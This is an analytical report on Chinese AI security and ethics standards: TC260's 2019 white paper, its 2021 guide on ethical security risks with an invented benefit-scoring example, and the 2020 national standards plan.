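Biometric systems, which identify people by features such as faces or fingerprints, are vulnerable to "hill-climbing" attacks. The attacker submits a false sample and repeatedly makes small changes to it, keeping each change that raises the matching score, until the system accepts the sample. One defence is to hide the exact score, because the attacker then cannot tell which changes helped.

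### The two meanings of "abuse"

TC260 uses "abuse" to mean either improper or malicious use of AI that creates security threats, or use of AI that causes "uncontrollable security risks".

The 2019 white paper on AI security warns that AI is automating cyberattacks that used to require many skilled people, and that it helps criminals target and conceal the spread of "bad information" (不良信息). The paper does not explain whether this term means fraud, false news, politically unwelcome material or all of these.

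The white paper describes a 2017 case in which criminals in Zhejiang, Hubei and other places used speech synthesis to pose as their victims' relatives. It does not give the number of victims or the amount of money lost, but the case shows that voice imitation was already a practical problem in China two years before the paper was published.

The other case concerns CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that website visitors type to prove they are human. In 2018, a team at China's Northwest University built an AI solver. After the team optimised it with only 500 CAPTCHAs from a target website, it could solve one within 0.05 seconds.

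The research is probably the study that Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Take an AI Approach to Text CAPTCHAs* attributes to Northwest, Lancaster and Peking universities. The solver used a generative adversarial network, which can produce artificial examples, so it may have trained on more than the 500 codes. Lancaster University's *New attack could make website security captchas obsolete* quotes the lead student author, Guixin Ye, as saying websites should abandon text CAPTCHAs. Ye also warned that attackers could use the method to send spam, steal personal data or forge identities.

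The second meaning is less clear. The working group explains it with three terms from a draft report by ISO and IEC:

- **Misuse** is relying too much on AI, as when a driver stops watching the road because the car steers itself.
- **Disuse** is relying on it too little, as when a doctor ignores a correct warning.
- **Abuse** is building an AI system without enough respect for the interests of its users.

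None of these terms describes a machine that people cannot control. The white paper then says that the limits on the use of a new technology are difficult to control, and gives face swapping, forged handwriting, imitated voices and chatbots as examples. "Uncontrollable" therefore seems to refer to a technology spreading from acceptable uses to doubtful or illegal ones. This resembles CESI's concern in 2018 about a technology that anyone could build and spread.

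The two meanings also overlap, since voice imitation appears under both. The first may cover acts that are already clearly wrong, while the second covers technologies whose proper limits are still unsettled. Standards are better suited to the unsettled cases, where they could, for example, set rules on consent or labelling for face-swapping apps.

### Weapons, public opinion and society

The working group discusses autonomous weapons twice. Under national security, it describes weapons that recognise and strike targets automatically, along with AI for camouflage and radio communications. It expects such systems to speed up combat and strengthen combat capabilities, and also calls military AI a threat to national defence.

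The white paper uses stronger language about personal safety. It describes "killer bees" (杀人蜂), probably small armed drones, that could find and attack targets automatically. It warns that allowing AI weapons to choose and kill people would gravely threaten human safety and freedom. Its recommendations do not include a ban, a requirement for human approval of an attack, or a standard for military systems, which were much further from the committee's usual work than door locks and smart speakers.

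The white paper describes how an operator could manipulate opinion by collecting data on people's behaviour, using machine learning to infer their political leanings and sending each group content tailored to it. Programs that imitate human speech can then influence the recipients' judgement further. The white paper treats malicious use of these techniques as a danger to national security, but does not say whether the warning also covers political messages from the state or a domestic company.

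AI can have other effects even without an attack or a fault. Automation may cost less educated workers their jobs and increase inequality in the long run. A companion robot that is always considerate and obedient may reduce people's need for human company. The white paper also raises the questions of who should be liable when AI misdiagnoses a patient or causes a road accident, and whether an AI system should have some legal rights. It leaves these questions to the authorities, academics and industry.

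### From dangers to security properties

The working group next matches each danger with a property or principle that should counter it.

| Danger | Response |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | Fairness |
| Black-box algorithms | Explicability and transparency |
| Defects in algorithms | Robustness |
| Abuse | Controllability |
| Ethical and moral problems | Human orientation |
| Threats to data, privacy, software and hardware | Principles similar to those of traditional cybersecurity |

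This matching makes the ethical discussion more useful to engineers. A requirement such as "the system must still recognise a road sign in rain" is fairly easy to test, unlike "AI should benefit humanity". However, the table leaves out much of what a tester needs to know, such as how much rain and how many mistakes are acceptable.

TC260 sets out three principles of AI security:

1. **Human orientation.** Research, development and use should aim at human well-being and protect dignity, basic rights and freedoms.
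2. **Parity of authority and responsibility.** Designers and operators should be answerable for results, through measures such as accurate records, audits and remedies. The April 2019 ethical risk report had used the same phrase.
3. **Classification.** Standards should differ according to the maturity of a technology and the security needs of its field of use.

The third principle is the most useful to a standards committee. It allows stricter rules for a medical device than for a music recommender, although the white paper does not define any levels.

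They also list eight security attributes:

- **Confidentiality:** unauthorised people cannot obtain the models or data.
- **Integrity:** nobody can tamper with, replace or forge parts of the system at any stage of its life.
- **Availability:** users can reach the system when they should, and it recovers quickly after an incident.
- **Controllability:** people can control AI assets to prevent intentional or unintentional abuse.
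- **Robustness:** the system keeps performing despite interference, unusual input or harsh conditions, and its safeguards limit accidental injuries.
- **Transparency:** people can see the system's functions, components and processes, to a degree that depends on the application.
- **Fairness:** diverse design teams and representative data help to prevent discriminatory results.
- **Privacy:** personal information receives protection under rules such as consent and minimum use.

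The first three are traditional aims of cybersecurity. The white paper also counts controllability as a traditional attribute, which helps explain how it defines the term. Robustness covers accidental injury as well as attacks, so the paper does include safety in the ordinary English sense.

Some of the definitions would be weak tests. The definition of fairness describes measures a developer should take but sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. A company could hire a diverse team, collect representative data and still sell an algorithm that treated women worse than men. The definition of transparency does not require disclosure of source code or data, so the conflict between transparency and trade secrets in CESI's 2018 paper remains.

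#### Controllability

The 2019 white paper defines controllability as verifiability and predictability. A verifiable system keeps records and allows people to test whether it works. The paper does not define predictability, but it states elsewhere that the behaviour of a system that learns after deployment may be hard to predict. Such a system is less controllable under the paper's own definition, but the paper does not conclude that sensitive services should avoid it or that it needs closer supervision.

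The stated purpose of control is to prevent abuse. That is not enough for an operator who wants to stop a system that is behaving badly when no one is abusing it. A later ISO and IEC document partly addresses this. It covers observing a system's state, transferring control and handling uncertainty during the transfer, according to ASN's catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. For a self-driving car, this would mean that the driver can see what the car is doing and has enough time to take over.

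The 2019 white paper's survey of foreign work includes the IEEE project P7009, on fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous systems. IBM's contribution to the appendix contains the principle that humans should continue to control AI. But TC260's definition doesn't include fail-safe mechanisms or the transfer of control.

### AI security as part of cybersecurity

TC260 concludes that AI security "is still a part of cybersecurity" and adapts its definition of AI security from China's Cybersecurity Law. Under this definition, AI security means taking the necessary measures to prevent attacks, intrusions, interference, destruction, illegal use and accidents, so that an AI system keeps running stably and reliably. The system should follow the principles of human orientation and of parity of authority and responsibility. The definition lists all of the eight attributes except controllability.

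The omission may be a drafting slip, since the white paper had just defined controllability as a response to abuse. It still matters, because anyone who quotes only the final definition will miss the attribute that deals most directly with human control.

Treating AI as part of cybersecurity has practical advantages. It bases the work on an existing law and lets engineers use familiar methods, such as looking for vulnerabilities and simulating attacks. It also discourages companies from neglecting passwords and software updates while they worry about more unusual dangers. The committee also had an institutional interest in this view, because it placed AI within the committee's field.

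The disadvantage of this definition is that a stable and reliable system can still do harm. An autonomous weapon that always hits its chosen target would be robust and available, and good security could keep its data confidential. Human orientation might rule the weapon out, but the paper gives no test for that principle. Job losses and dependence on companion robots also fit the definition poorly, although the paper lists both as dangers.

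CAICT, a Chinese research institute for information and communications technology, had framed the subject more broadly in its own AI security white paper. The excerpts that DigiChina published in February 2019 begin with long-standing worries about machines that imitate or replace human intelligence, and mention Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

TC260 could have covered such worries without giving up its cybersecurity approach. ETSI (2019), a European standards organisation, announced a group on securing AI on 2 October 2019, the same month as TC260's paper. The group's remit includes threats to AI systems from other AIs. ETSI also anticipated that autonomous systems might make decisions against the people who rely on them, "either by design or as a result of malicious intent".

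### Six families of proposed standards

The working group arranges the standards it wants in six families:

1. **Foundations:** terminology, a reference architecture and basic security requirements.
2. **Data, algorithms and models:** security of data sets, privacy and trustworthy models. Standards on models would cover robustness, bias and recovery in extreme situations.
3. **Technologies and systems:** open source frameworks, computing facilities, secure engineering and defensive techniques such as detecting swapped faces.
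4. **Management and services:** risk management, supply chains, safe operation and the abilities of service providers.
5. **Testing and evaluation:** indicators and methods for checking algorithms, systems and applications.
6. **Products and applications:** rules for particular products, such as self-driving cars, door locks, smart speakers and customer service systems.

The families can be used together. For a smart speaker, the foundations would supply the definitions, the second family would set rules for protecting the recordings, and the fifth would provide the tests. A product standard could combine these and add requirements for the microphone and physical ports. Product committees would not have to start from scratch, and there would be fewer contradictions between standards.

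The testing standards address the hardest problem. If a system has more possible states than anyone can examine, a good test score shows only that it handled the tested cases. The proposed standards on safe operation and emergency response could help after a product goes into use, but the plan does not specify how often developers should retest a learning system or which changes should require a new assessment.

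None of the families contains a standard for autonomous weapons or political manipulation. Detecting swapped faces could help against some false videos, but not against accurate videos that a campaign sends only to particular groups of voters.

### The recommendations

The 2019 white paper on AI security makes seven recommendations. It calls on China to build a coherent system of standards, speed up work in key areas, test standards in pilot companies, train specialists and take a larger part in international work. It also proposes an early warning mechanism for highly dangerous AI risks and better support for government supervision.

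AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces the paper's recommendations in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024). The entry gives the proposal date as November 2024, but the text is from the 2019 paper.

For the order of work, the drafters suggest giving priority to urgent needs and letting security incidents drive the process. They name seven early projects:

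- a security reference framework
- data set security
- data labelling security
- trustworthy machine learning models
- open source framework security
- a guide to the secure use of AI
- requirements for providers of AI security services

Learning from incidents works well for frequent, limited harms. After several leaks by labelling contractors, for example, a committee would know a good deal about what to require of such contractors. Learning this way works badly for rare disasters, because the first one may do unacceptable damage.

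The early warning mechanism could make up for some of this weakness. The white paper proposes compiling and classifying a catalogue of AI technologies, products and applications that may have severe effects, then developing a warning plan and standards for managing the risks. It calls for the mechanism "as soon as possible", which suggests serious concern about severe risks. But it does not name any entry for the catalogue, set a threshold for inclusion or assign the work to an organisation.

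The white paper recommends monitoring AI throughout its life, from design and data collection to the market, to prevent illegal use and use outside its intended purpose. It also recommends rules for buying AI in telecommunications, energy, transport, electricity and finance, where problems with a supplier could affect many people.

### Two cases from companies

An appendix describes nine security projects at companies and Tsinghua University. Alibaba's project responds directly to the CAPTCHA problem. Criminals had collected large numbers of verification images and trained programs to read them with more than 80 percent accuracy. They used these programs to steal accounts and exploit discount coupons.

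At the end of 2018, Alibaba introduced a test on its shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. The test asks a common-sense question, such as which of several objects and animals is the shortest, and shows the possible answers as pictures of text. Alibaba adds small disturbances to the pictures that people can ignore but that confuse a program trying to read them. Alibaba thus uses adversarial examples, one of the white paper's four kinds of attack, as a defence.

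Alibaba reports that people took about nine seconds to complete the test and passed 90 percent of the time. It describes the test as extremely difficult for machines but gives no pass rate for them, so it is hard to judge how well the test worked against criminals. The protection was also likely to be temporary, because better AI can read altered text and answer common-sense questions.

Baidu's project, AdvBox, tests and strengthens models against adversarial examples. To detect a suspicious input *x*, it first records the model's answer, *f(x)*. It then transforms the input in two ways, perhaps by compressing or blurring a picture, and records the answers *f(T₁(x))* and *f(T₂(x))*. The differences between these answers and the original one are *d₁* and *d₂*. If the larger difference exceeds a set threshold, ε, AdvBox treats the input as an attack:

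max(*d₁*, *d₂*) > ε

The method relies on adversarial examples being fragile. A model should still recognize a normal picture of a cat after slight blurring, but its answer may change if the picture was altered to fool it. A low threshold for flagging such changes catches more attacks but also rejects more honest users, and an attacker who knows the transformations can try to design a picture that still fools the model after they are applied.

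Baidu acknowledges that testing a limited number of samples cannot prove a model secure, so it also uses formal verification, a mathematical method, to find how large a disturbance the model can safely withstand. In extreme situations, AdvBox automatically disables the model and an alternative takes over. This is the closest thing to a working stop mechanism in the white paper, but Baidu does not say what triggers it or whether the alternative is a person or another program.

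## The 2021 guide on preventing AI ethical security risks

TC260 issued its practice guide on preventing AI ethical security risks on 5 January 2021, about fourteen months after its white paper on AI security went online. Unlike the white paper, the guide offers advice that companies and individuals can follow immediately. It covers harm that an AI system can cause without being attacked, sometimes while working as its makers intended.

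The guide's Chinese text was unavailable, so this account relies on secondary sources. A SESEC notice describes its scope and structure, and *China “standardises” AI ethics*, a commentary from the same month by the law firm Freshfields, paraphrases the guide's main duties in English. The Chinese names of the risks come from *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a presentation on the ethical risks and governance of AI by CCID, a research institute that supports the industry ministry. The presentation lists the guide as a reference for companies but does not credit the risk categories to it.

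### Scope and sources

The guide is for organisations and individuals who research, develop, design, manufacture, deploy or apply AI. TC260's May 2026 guide on the same subject has a wider audience, which according to SESEC includes regulators and testing institutions.

Freshfields adds that the 2021 guide applies to every form and use of AI and sets no detailed rules for particular sectors. The same advice therefore covers a music app and a hospital's diagnostic system. TC260's 2019 principle of classification, which allows stricter standards for sensitive uses, appears only in the guide's rule on decisions in fields such as health and welfare.

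Four years later, CCID consulted more than ten Chinese AI companies, including Huawei, Tencent and JD.com, and reported that they still wanted supervision to distinguish better between uses and levels of risk. They also asked for clearer rules, though the unclear terms they mentioned came from other regulations.

The guide begins with definitions and a list of risks, then covers prevention at greater length. According to SESEC, the prevention part sets out basic requirements, followed by separate advice on research and development, design and manufacture, deployment and application, and use by customers. These categories follow much the same order as CESI's 2018 list of roles that needed legal duties, but the guide's duties are voluntary.

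Neither SESEC nor Freshfields names the guide's drafters. Many AI companies helped write TC260's 2019 white paper, but these two sources don't show whether companies also helped write the duties they were supposed to follow under the guide.

According to Freshfields, the guide builds on TC260's 2019 white paper and cites the OECD's AI principles. China is not an OECD member, but in June 2019 it joined the other G20 countries in endorsing principles drawn from the OECD's.

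Xu (2021) reported in *Artificial intelligence developers, suppliers in China receive guidelines on ethical risks* that the guide was based on a 2019 document advocating fairness, security and the protection of privacy. This could be the white paper, which lists fairness and privacy among its security attributes. It could equally be the *Governance Principles for the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), eight principles issued that June by an expert committee under the science ministry. The committee asked for suggestions online and consulted various parties before settling its text, which went some way towards the public consensus that CESI had wanted in 2018.

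Freshfields thought none of the guide's general principles were new. It found the same concerns in earlier documents from Singapore's monetary authority, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner and the European Union. It was more interested in the guide's specific recommendations. SESEC took the guide as a sign that China had begun to attach great importance to ethical security risks, after standards work that focused on technology and its uses. That is a fair description of most standards projects, but CESI and TC260 had both discussed ethics at some length in their white papers.

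### What counts as an ethical security risk

According to SESEC, TC260 wrote the guide because AI might damage society's values, violate people's rights, lead to unfair treatment or make it unclear who is responsible. These examples cover what can be harmed, but not how.

CCID's definition traces AI ethical risk to the technology's characteristics, how people use it or defects in management, and counts as harm anything that infringes personal rights, disrupts social order or violates human values. The definition is slightly circular, since it explains "ethical risk" partly as "ethical risk", but the three causes are useful. A face recognition system might cause harm because it works poorly in the dark, because a shop uses it to track customers without their consent, or because nobody at the shop is responsible for correcting its mistakes. An engineer working alone could fix only the first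 of these problems.

Ethical security risk is much easier to apply than the 2019 white paper's definition of AI security risk when there is no attacker. If a bank's algorithm turns down good customers from one district, those customers need protection even though the bank's data and model may be secure.

This wider definition requires much more judgement to apply. Investigators can often establish whether somebody copied a model, but whether an AI system has harmed "social values" depends on which values they have in mind, and people disagree about that.

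### The five kinds of risk

CCID divides AI ethical risks into five kinds. Four correspond closely to SESEC's examples from the guide, and the fifth is loss of control. The guide probably uses the same division, but its definitions may differ from CCID's, which date from four years later. The table pairs CCID's definitions with the earlier principles they most resemble. These pairings are an interpretation, and neither CCID nor TC260 is known to have made them.

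| Risk | CCID's definition | Governance principle of June 2019 | Nearest idea in the white papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement (侵权性风险) | Direct violation of a person's rights and interests | Respect for privacy | Human interests (2018), privacy (2019) |
| Discrimination (歧视性风险) | Unjust judgements or decisions about particular groups | Fairness and justice | Fairness (2019) |
| Social risk (社会性风险) | Harm to public order through misuse, abuse or technical limitations | Harmony and friendliness | Human interests (2018), human orientation (2019) |
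| Responsibility risk (责任性风险) | Difficulty in deciding who is responsible after harm occurs | Shared responsibility | Liability (2018), parity of authority and responsibility (2019) |
| Loss of control (失控性风险) | AI's behaviour and effects go beyond what humans have preset, understand and can control | Security and controllability | Controllability (2019) |

**Infringement** is broader than the principle of privacy, because CCID includes harm to life and health, personal information, and intellectual property. CCID probably includes intellectual property because of disputes over training generative AI on copyrighted work, which were much less prominent when TC260 wrote its guide.

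Discrimination concerns how a system treats groups, so a system that refuses people at random may treat each of them badly without discriminating. Even a system with a very low error rate may discriminate if nearly all of its errors affect one group. To detect discrimination, a company therefore needs to compare results between groups, which is difficult if privacy rules prevent it from recording which group each person belongs to.

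The social category is the broadest. Under the earlier governance principles, developers and users should avoid *wuyong* (误用, misuse) and should not tolerate *lanyong* (滥用, abuse) or *eyong* (恶用, malicious use) at all. The softer rule for misuse makes sense if it means honest mistakes. CCID mentions misuse and abuse but adds the limitations of the technology itself, so false information that a faulty model produces by accident falls into the same category as deliberate fraud. The two need quite different remedies, because better testing may prevent the accident but will not deter a fraudster. Part of TC260's 2019 white paper also used "misuse" more narrowly, to mean relying on AI too much.

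Responsibility risk is unusual because it concerns what happens after harm. If a hospital, a software company and a doctor all deny responsibility for a wrong diagnosis, the patient is harmed first by the diagnosis and again when no one will answer for it. CCID attributes this partly to decisions that people cannot understand or predict and partly to the complicated relations among those involved. Good records help with both problems, but they don't settle how the blame should be shared.

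The definition of "loss of control" refers to a system going beyond what people have preset, what they understand and what they can control. If going beyond any one of these is enough, many ordinary deep learning systems already qualify, because nobody fully understands how they reach their answers. If a system has to go beyond all three, the category covers only rare and serious cases. The definition differs from TC260's 2019 idea of controllability, which was mainly about preventing abuse by people, because under CCID's wording a system can be out of control even when nobody is abusing it.

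CCID also uses the category for a slower loss, the weakening of people's own abilities. It warns of "cognitive offloading", or leaving one's thinking to a machine, and of "algorithm superstition". An official who has approved an algorithm's suggestions for ten years may still have the authority to overrule it but no longer know when to do so.

Three of the eight governance principles have no matching risk in the guide: inclusiveness and sharing, open collaboration, and agile governance. The first two describe benefits that AI should bring, so they are hard to restate as risks. Agile governance is a method of regulation, and the guide presents it as a duty.

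Rewriting principles as risks makes them easier to act on. A manager who reads that AI should be fair may not know where to begin, but she can ask a team to check whether a product treats some groups worse than others and make somebody responsible for the answer. Risk managers normally also estimate how likely and serious each risk is, so they can deal with the worst first. Neither SESEC nor Freshfields mentions a scale in the guide for rating risks this way.

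### Duties for each role

Freshfields lists the duties without sorting them by role. The arrangement below groups them by the stages that SESEC describes, though some could belong to more than one stage.

#### All parties

The most general duty is to use agile governance to keep reducing ethical and security risks throughout a product's life. Agile governance means frequent checks and corrections instead of a single approval before launch, so it suits AI that keeps learning after it goes into use.

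However, the duty to reduce risk continually has no required rate or end point, so a company could meet it by cutting a serious risk by one percent a year. Without a level of safety that a product must reach before launch, companies could also use agile governance as an excuse to release products early and fix them later.

#### Researchers and developers

Developers should document their key decisions, including their choice of data sets and algorithms, and set up ways to trace ethical risks back to their source. If a hiring system disadvantages older people, an investigator could then find that the developer chose a data set with few applicants over fifty, and perhaps also that someone had warned against it.

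Recording these decisions addresses responsibility risk most directly, and it takes little work compared with reconstructing them years later. A useful record has to include reasons as well as results. An investigator would learn very little from "We used data set B", but a great deal from "we used data set B because data set A cost more, although A had more older applicants". Freshfields does not mention how long developers should keep such records or who may see them. CESI's 2018 white paper had left a similar question about trade secrets open.

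Neither SESEC nor Freshfields mentions a clause urging caution in research on AI that can copy or improve itself, but both accounts are short, so the guide may still contain one. Such a clause would most naturally apply to researchers and developers, because manufacturers and deployers usually work with systems that already have their basic abilities. It would still permit the research, but it would need to explain what counts as self-improvement, because the same caution would be excessive for weak forms and possibly inadequate for much stronger ones. A shopping site's recommender improves itself in a weak sense when it learns from the day's clicks, while a program that rewrites its own training code does so in a much stronger sense.

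#### Designers and manufacturers

Products should have fail-safe mechanisms, including a way for people to intervene manually, and incidents should be reviewed afterwards. A fail-safe puts a system into a less dangerous state when something goes wrong. For a delivery robot, this may mean stopping at the side of the pavement. For a system that monitors hospital patients, switching off could be the most dangerous response, so the designer would need to make it hand the work over to a nurse. Manual intervention therefore requires both a control, such as a button, and an available person who knows enough to take over.

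The guide goes further than TC260's 2019 definition of controllability. Freshfields thought that the guide, like the frameworks in Singapore and Hong Kong, aims at proper human oversight, but gives companies less structured guidance on how to organise it.

The next duty is to explain a product's functions, limitations, security risks and possible effects to users accurately, completely and unambiguously. These qualities can conflict. A complete account of a medical system's limitations might be two hundred pages long, and few patients would read it. Freshfields also noted that the guide has nothing close to the detailed recommendations and illustrations in British guidance on explaining AI decisions.

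Such an explanation covers the product as a whole. A borrower might learn from it that a system uses income and past debts, but not that her loan was refused because of a missed payment in 2017. The duty, at least as Freshfields describes it, is therefore weaker than the transparency CESI asked for in 2018.

#### Deployers

The guide's strictest advice is that deployers should not rely on AI as the sole basis for decisions in public services, financial services, health, welfare and education. These fields are a sensible choice because a wrong decision about a loan, an operation or a school place can affect somebody for years. Freshfields' summary contains no exceptions, but the Chinese wording may be narrower, for example by covering only important decisions. A company would need to check this before redesigning its service.

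The duty to offer alternatives that do not use AI extends to other sectors. One reason is that AI may not suit some people, such as those whose disabilities prevent them from using a face scanner. The other is that people may prefer not to use AI. The second reason is generous, because people don't have to prove that the AI would treat them badly. Accommodating that preference could be expensive for companies that introduced AI so they could close offices and telephone lines.

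Deployers should also give users easy-to-reach channels for feedback and complaints. These channels help the person who complains and can show developers how a product fails outside the laboratory.

#### Users

According to SESEC, the guide includes advice on use by customers, but neither SESEC nor Freshfields describes that advice. In its summary of how China governs AI, CCID expects users to use AI reasonably and to supervise AI products through available channels.

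It is also unclear who counts as a user. When a bank buys a credit-scoring program, the bank's employees operate it, but the results affect borrowers, who may have no say in whether the bank uses it and may not know that it does. If "user" means the bank, the duty to explain limitations could be met without telling the borrowers about them.

### An invented example: scoring benefit applications

Suppose a city office buys an AI system to score applications for housing benefit. In one year the system scores 10,000 applications, and the office refuses everyone below a cut-off. The office later finds that it wrongly refused 400 people, or 4 percent of all applicants, because of the system. These figures are invented.

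| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 400 | 6,600 | 7,000 |
| Not eligible | 2,800 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Total | 3,200 | 6,800 | 10,000 |

The error rate depends on which applicants the office counts. The 400 people are 4 percent of all applicants, 5.7 percent of eligible applicants (400 ÷ 7,000) and 12.5 percent of refused applicants (400 ÷ 3,200). All three figures are correct, but a refused applicant would probably care most that one refusal in eight was wrong.

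Suppose also that the supplier's tests had predicted only 100 wrongful refusals. The office then moved the income box on its paper form. The system could no longer find the figure on many forms and treated missing incomes as high. Applicants with disabilities were more likely to apply on paper, so the change affected them more than others.

#### The risks

The 400 people lost money they were entitled to. This fits CCID's definition of infringement, which covers interests as well as rights, although none of its examples concerns public benefits. It would be a separate infringement if the office had given the system personal data that applicants had not agreed to share.

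The office has to compare groups to check for discrimination. Say 1,000 of the eligible applicants have a disability, and the office wrongly refused 130 of them, or 13 percent, and 270 of the other 6,000, or 4.5 percent. An eligible applicant with a disability was almost three times as likely to be wrongly refused. Most people would call this discriminatory even though nobody intended it, and the average of 4 percent would have hidden it. The accounts of the guide give no figure for how large a gap is acceptable, so the office would have had to decide for itself whether to act if the rates had been 5 and 4.5 percent.

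Whether there is a social risk depends on what the supplier sold. If the supplier designed the system to pick out urgent cases and the office used it to refuse people, the office misused it. If the supplier advertised the system for refusals, the harm comes from the technology's limitations, which CCID's definition also covers. But the definition requires harm to public order, and 400 refusals over a year might not qualify unless they damaged trust in the whole benefits system.

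Responsibility is easier to recognise as a risk. The supplier can say its tests used the old form, the office can reply that nobody warned it against moving a box, and the official who signed the refusals may say she followed the score. Naming responsibility as a risk gives the office and the supplier a reason to settle such questions in their contract. The available accounts contain no rule for dividing the blame if the contract does not.

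CCID's definition is difficult to apply to loss of control. The system behaved in a way nobody had intended, and nobody understood its behavior until the office investigated, but the staff could have switched it off at any time that year. This was a loss of control if going beyond people's intentions is enough, but an ordinary, unnoticed fault if people must also be unable to stop the system.

#### The duties

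The rule on sole reliance matters most here. It applies because the office works in public services and welfare, so the office should not have refused people on the score alone. Each decision should also have involved a person, or at least some other evidence.

It is less certain what that part should be. If an official spends ten minutes on each of the 3,200 refusals, the office needs about 533 hours. If she spends thirty seconds on each, it needs about 27 hours, and she will probably agree with the score nearly every time. A person comes between the score and the decision in both cases, but she is likely to find many empty income boxes only in the first. The office could also add a second automatic check and argue that the score was no longer the sole basis for the decision. Freshfields' paraphrase does not rule this out, although doing so would defeat the apparent purpose.

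A non-AI alternative would have particularly helped applicants with disabilities, since the guide gives disability as its example of a reason to offer one. The office has to provide another route, and people who merely dislike AI should be able to take it. If 1,500 people do so and the office has one official to assess them, they may wait months while others receive an answer in a day. Someone who is behind with her rent may be unable to wait that long. Freshfields mentions no limit on the delay or cost of the alternative.

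The office should explain the system's limitations. It could accurately say either that the system wrongly refuses 4 percent of applicants or that one in eight refusals is wrong, but the second figure would encourage more people to appeal. A complete explanation should probably include both, together with the higher rate for people with disabilities, but the office may not know any of these figures when it introduces the system. It could only have passed on the supplier's estimate of 100 wrongful refusals, which turned out to be far too low.

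Complaints might have exposed the fault earlier. The office has to make complaining easy, but it can't assume that everyone will complain. If 60 of the 400 do, the other 340 still go without the benefit, and the office may conclude that the problem is small. It could measure the problem better by carefully reassessing 200 refusals chosen at random. With one in eight refusals wrong, it would expect to find about 25 mistakes, enough to show a serious fault. Freshfields lists no duty to take such samples, but an office that took agile governance seriously would have good reason to.

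An investigator could soon discover from the supplier's training and testing records that none of the forms it used had the new layout. The decision to move the box would be harder to trace. Freshfields describes the duty to keep records as covering key decisions in research and development, but the office changed the form after it had bought the system. The duty might therefore not cover that decision, even though it caused the harm. It might also not cover the office's choice of cut-off, which matters just as much because a lower cut-off would refuse fewer eligible people and approve more ineligible ones.

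A fail-safe needs a trigger. The office could suspend automatic scoring and return to manual assessment if more than 2 percent of applicants were wrongly refused, but it would have to choose that figure itself and would learn the true rate only after appeals or fresh assessments, perhaps months later. Watching for the cause would work better in this case. A sudden rise in applications with no readable income would have been visible within days, and the system could have passed those applications to an official instead of guessing.

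The duty to review incidents raises a similar problem, because 400 wrongful refusals in a year are only about eight a week. The harm built up through many small decisions that each looked normal, so there was no single event, such as a crash or break-in, to start a review. The office would have to decide how many mistakes make an incident, and it has some interest in choosing a high number.

Suppose the office finally corrects the form and wrongful refusals fall to 100 a year. It has reduced the risk by three quarters, as agile governance requires, but 100 people a year still lose money they are owed. The office may point out that its clerks refused 500 eligible people a year before it bought the system. By that comparison, even the faulty version was an improvement overall, though it could have been worse for people with disabilities if the clerks had treated them fairly. Neither SESEC nor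 Freshfields describes a test for whether an office may compare its system with the clerks it replaced, or whether a lower total can make up for worse treatment of one group.

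## The place of ethics and security in the standards plans of 2020 and 2021

China already had a national plan for formal AI standards when TC260 issued its practice guide in January 2021. That plan, the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), set targets for 2021 and 2023 and listed the areas in which committees should write standards. SAC and four other government bodies adopted it on 27 July 2020 and published it online two weeks later. The other four were the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency.

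According to its own July 2021 white paper, CESI led the design of this system with support from the General Working Group. The notice attached to the Chinese text of the Guidelines tells provincial authorities and the national technical committees to carry out the plan, and does not address companies.

### Targets and structure of the 2020 Guidelines

The opening sentence calls for basic, ethical, security and privacy standards to play a "leading role" in guiding all other standards, but the targets are more modest.

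- **By 2021:** settle the overall design of the system and the rules for writing standards, and finish preparatory research on more than 20 key standards, including some on ethics.
- **By 2023:** have a first version of the system in place, with priority for urgently needed standards on data, algorithms, systems and services, and build a platform for testing and verifying AI standards.

The 2021 target was for preparatory research, which comes before a standard has a project number, so it could be met without drafting any standards. It also set one total for technology and ethics together, so one or two ethics projects would have been enough. The 2023 target contains no reference to ethics.

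The plan has eight blocks, lettered A to H, with security and ethics last. China Electronics Standardization Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) had proposed six, in which security and ethics also came last. The extra blocks came from dividing the technology more finely. The right-hand column below gives the number of separate areas of work in the table at the end of the Guidelines.

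| Block | Contents | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| A. Basic standards | Terminology, reference architecture, testing and evaluation | 3 |
| B. Supporting technology and products | Big data, internet of things, cloud and edge computing, sensors, storage | 6 |
| C. Basic software and hardware | Chips, system software, development frameworks | 3 |
| D. General technologies | Machine learning, knowledge graphs, brain-inspired and quantum computing, pattern recognition | 5 |
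| E. Technologies for particular fields | Language, speech, vision, biometrics, virtual reality, human-computer interaction | 17 |
| F. Products and services | Robots, vehicles, terminals such as phones, AI services | 4 |
| G. Industry applications | Sixteen fields, from factories and farms to courts, public security and games | 16 |
| H. Security and ethics | Six areas of security and privacy, one of ethics | 7 |

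Block H has 7 of the 61 areas, and ethics has one. (The numbering in the English translation runs to 63, but two numbers have no entry.) As in the 2018 plan, security and ethics apply across the other blocks, and block H is meant to "establish a compliance system for AI".

The count leaves out some safety work in other blocks. Block F includes the safe use of service robots, the smart cities part of block G includes assessing the risks of AI in complex urban environments, and healthcare includes medical privacy.

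### What the security and ethics block was to contain

The six areas of security are the six families of standards that TC260 proposed in October 2019, in the same order. They run from basic concepts to products. For products, the Guidelines name door locks, smart speakers, customer service and "intelligent risk control", which usually means software that looks for fraud and bad loans. The Guidelines also include, in some form, the seven early projects that TC260 had suggested, such as data labelling and open source frameworks.

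TC260 thus had considerable influence on the security half of the block, but the Guidelines leave out its proposals for an early warning mechanism and a catalogue of highly dangerous AI. Both would have required somebody to decide which technologies were too risky, while the areas that remain mostly require ordinary technical documents.

The English version calls for standards on the "reliability" of algorithms and models, but the Chinese word, *kexinlai* (可信赖), means "trustworthy". A model that gives the same answer every time is reliable in the narrow sense, even if it consistently treats one group of people unfairly. Trustworthiness normally covers fairness as well as consistency.

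The Guidelines describe ethics in one sentence. Ethics standards would set requirements to deal with the effects of AI services on the law and on "traditional moral ethics". The priority fields are healthcare, transport, emergency rescue and "other special industries". A box of priority tasks in the English version also lists healthcare and emergency response but omits transport. The Guidelines do not explain the choice of fields, but a machine's decision can quickly lead to a death in any of the three named fields.

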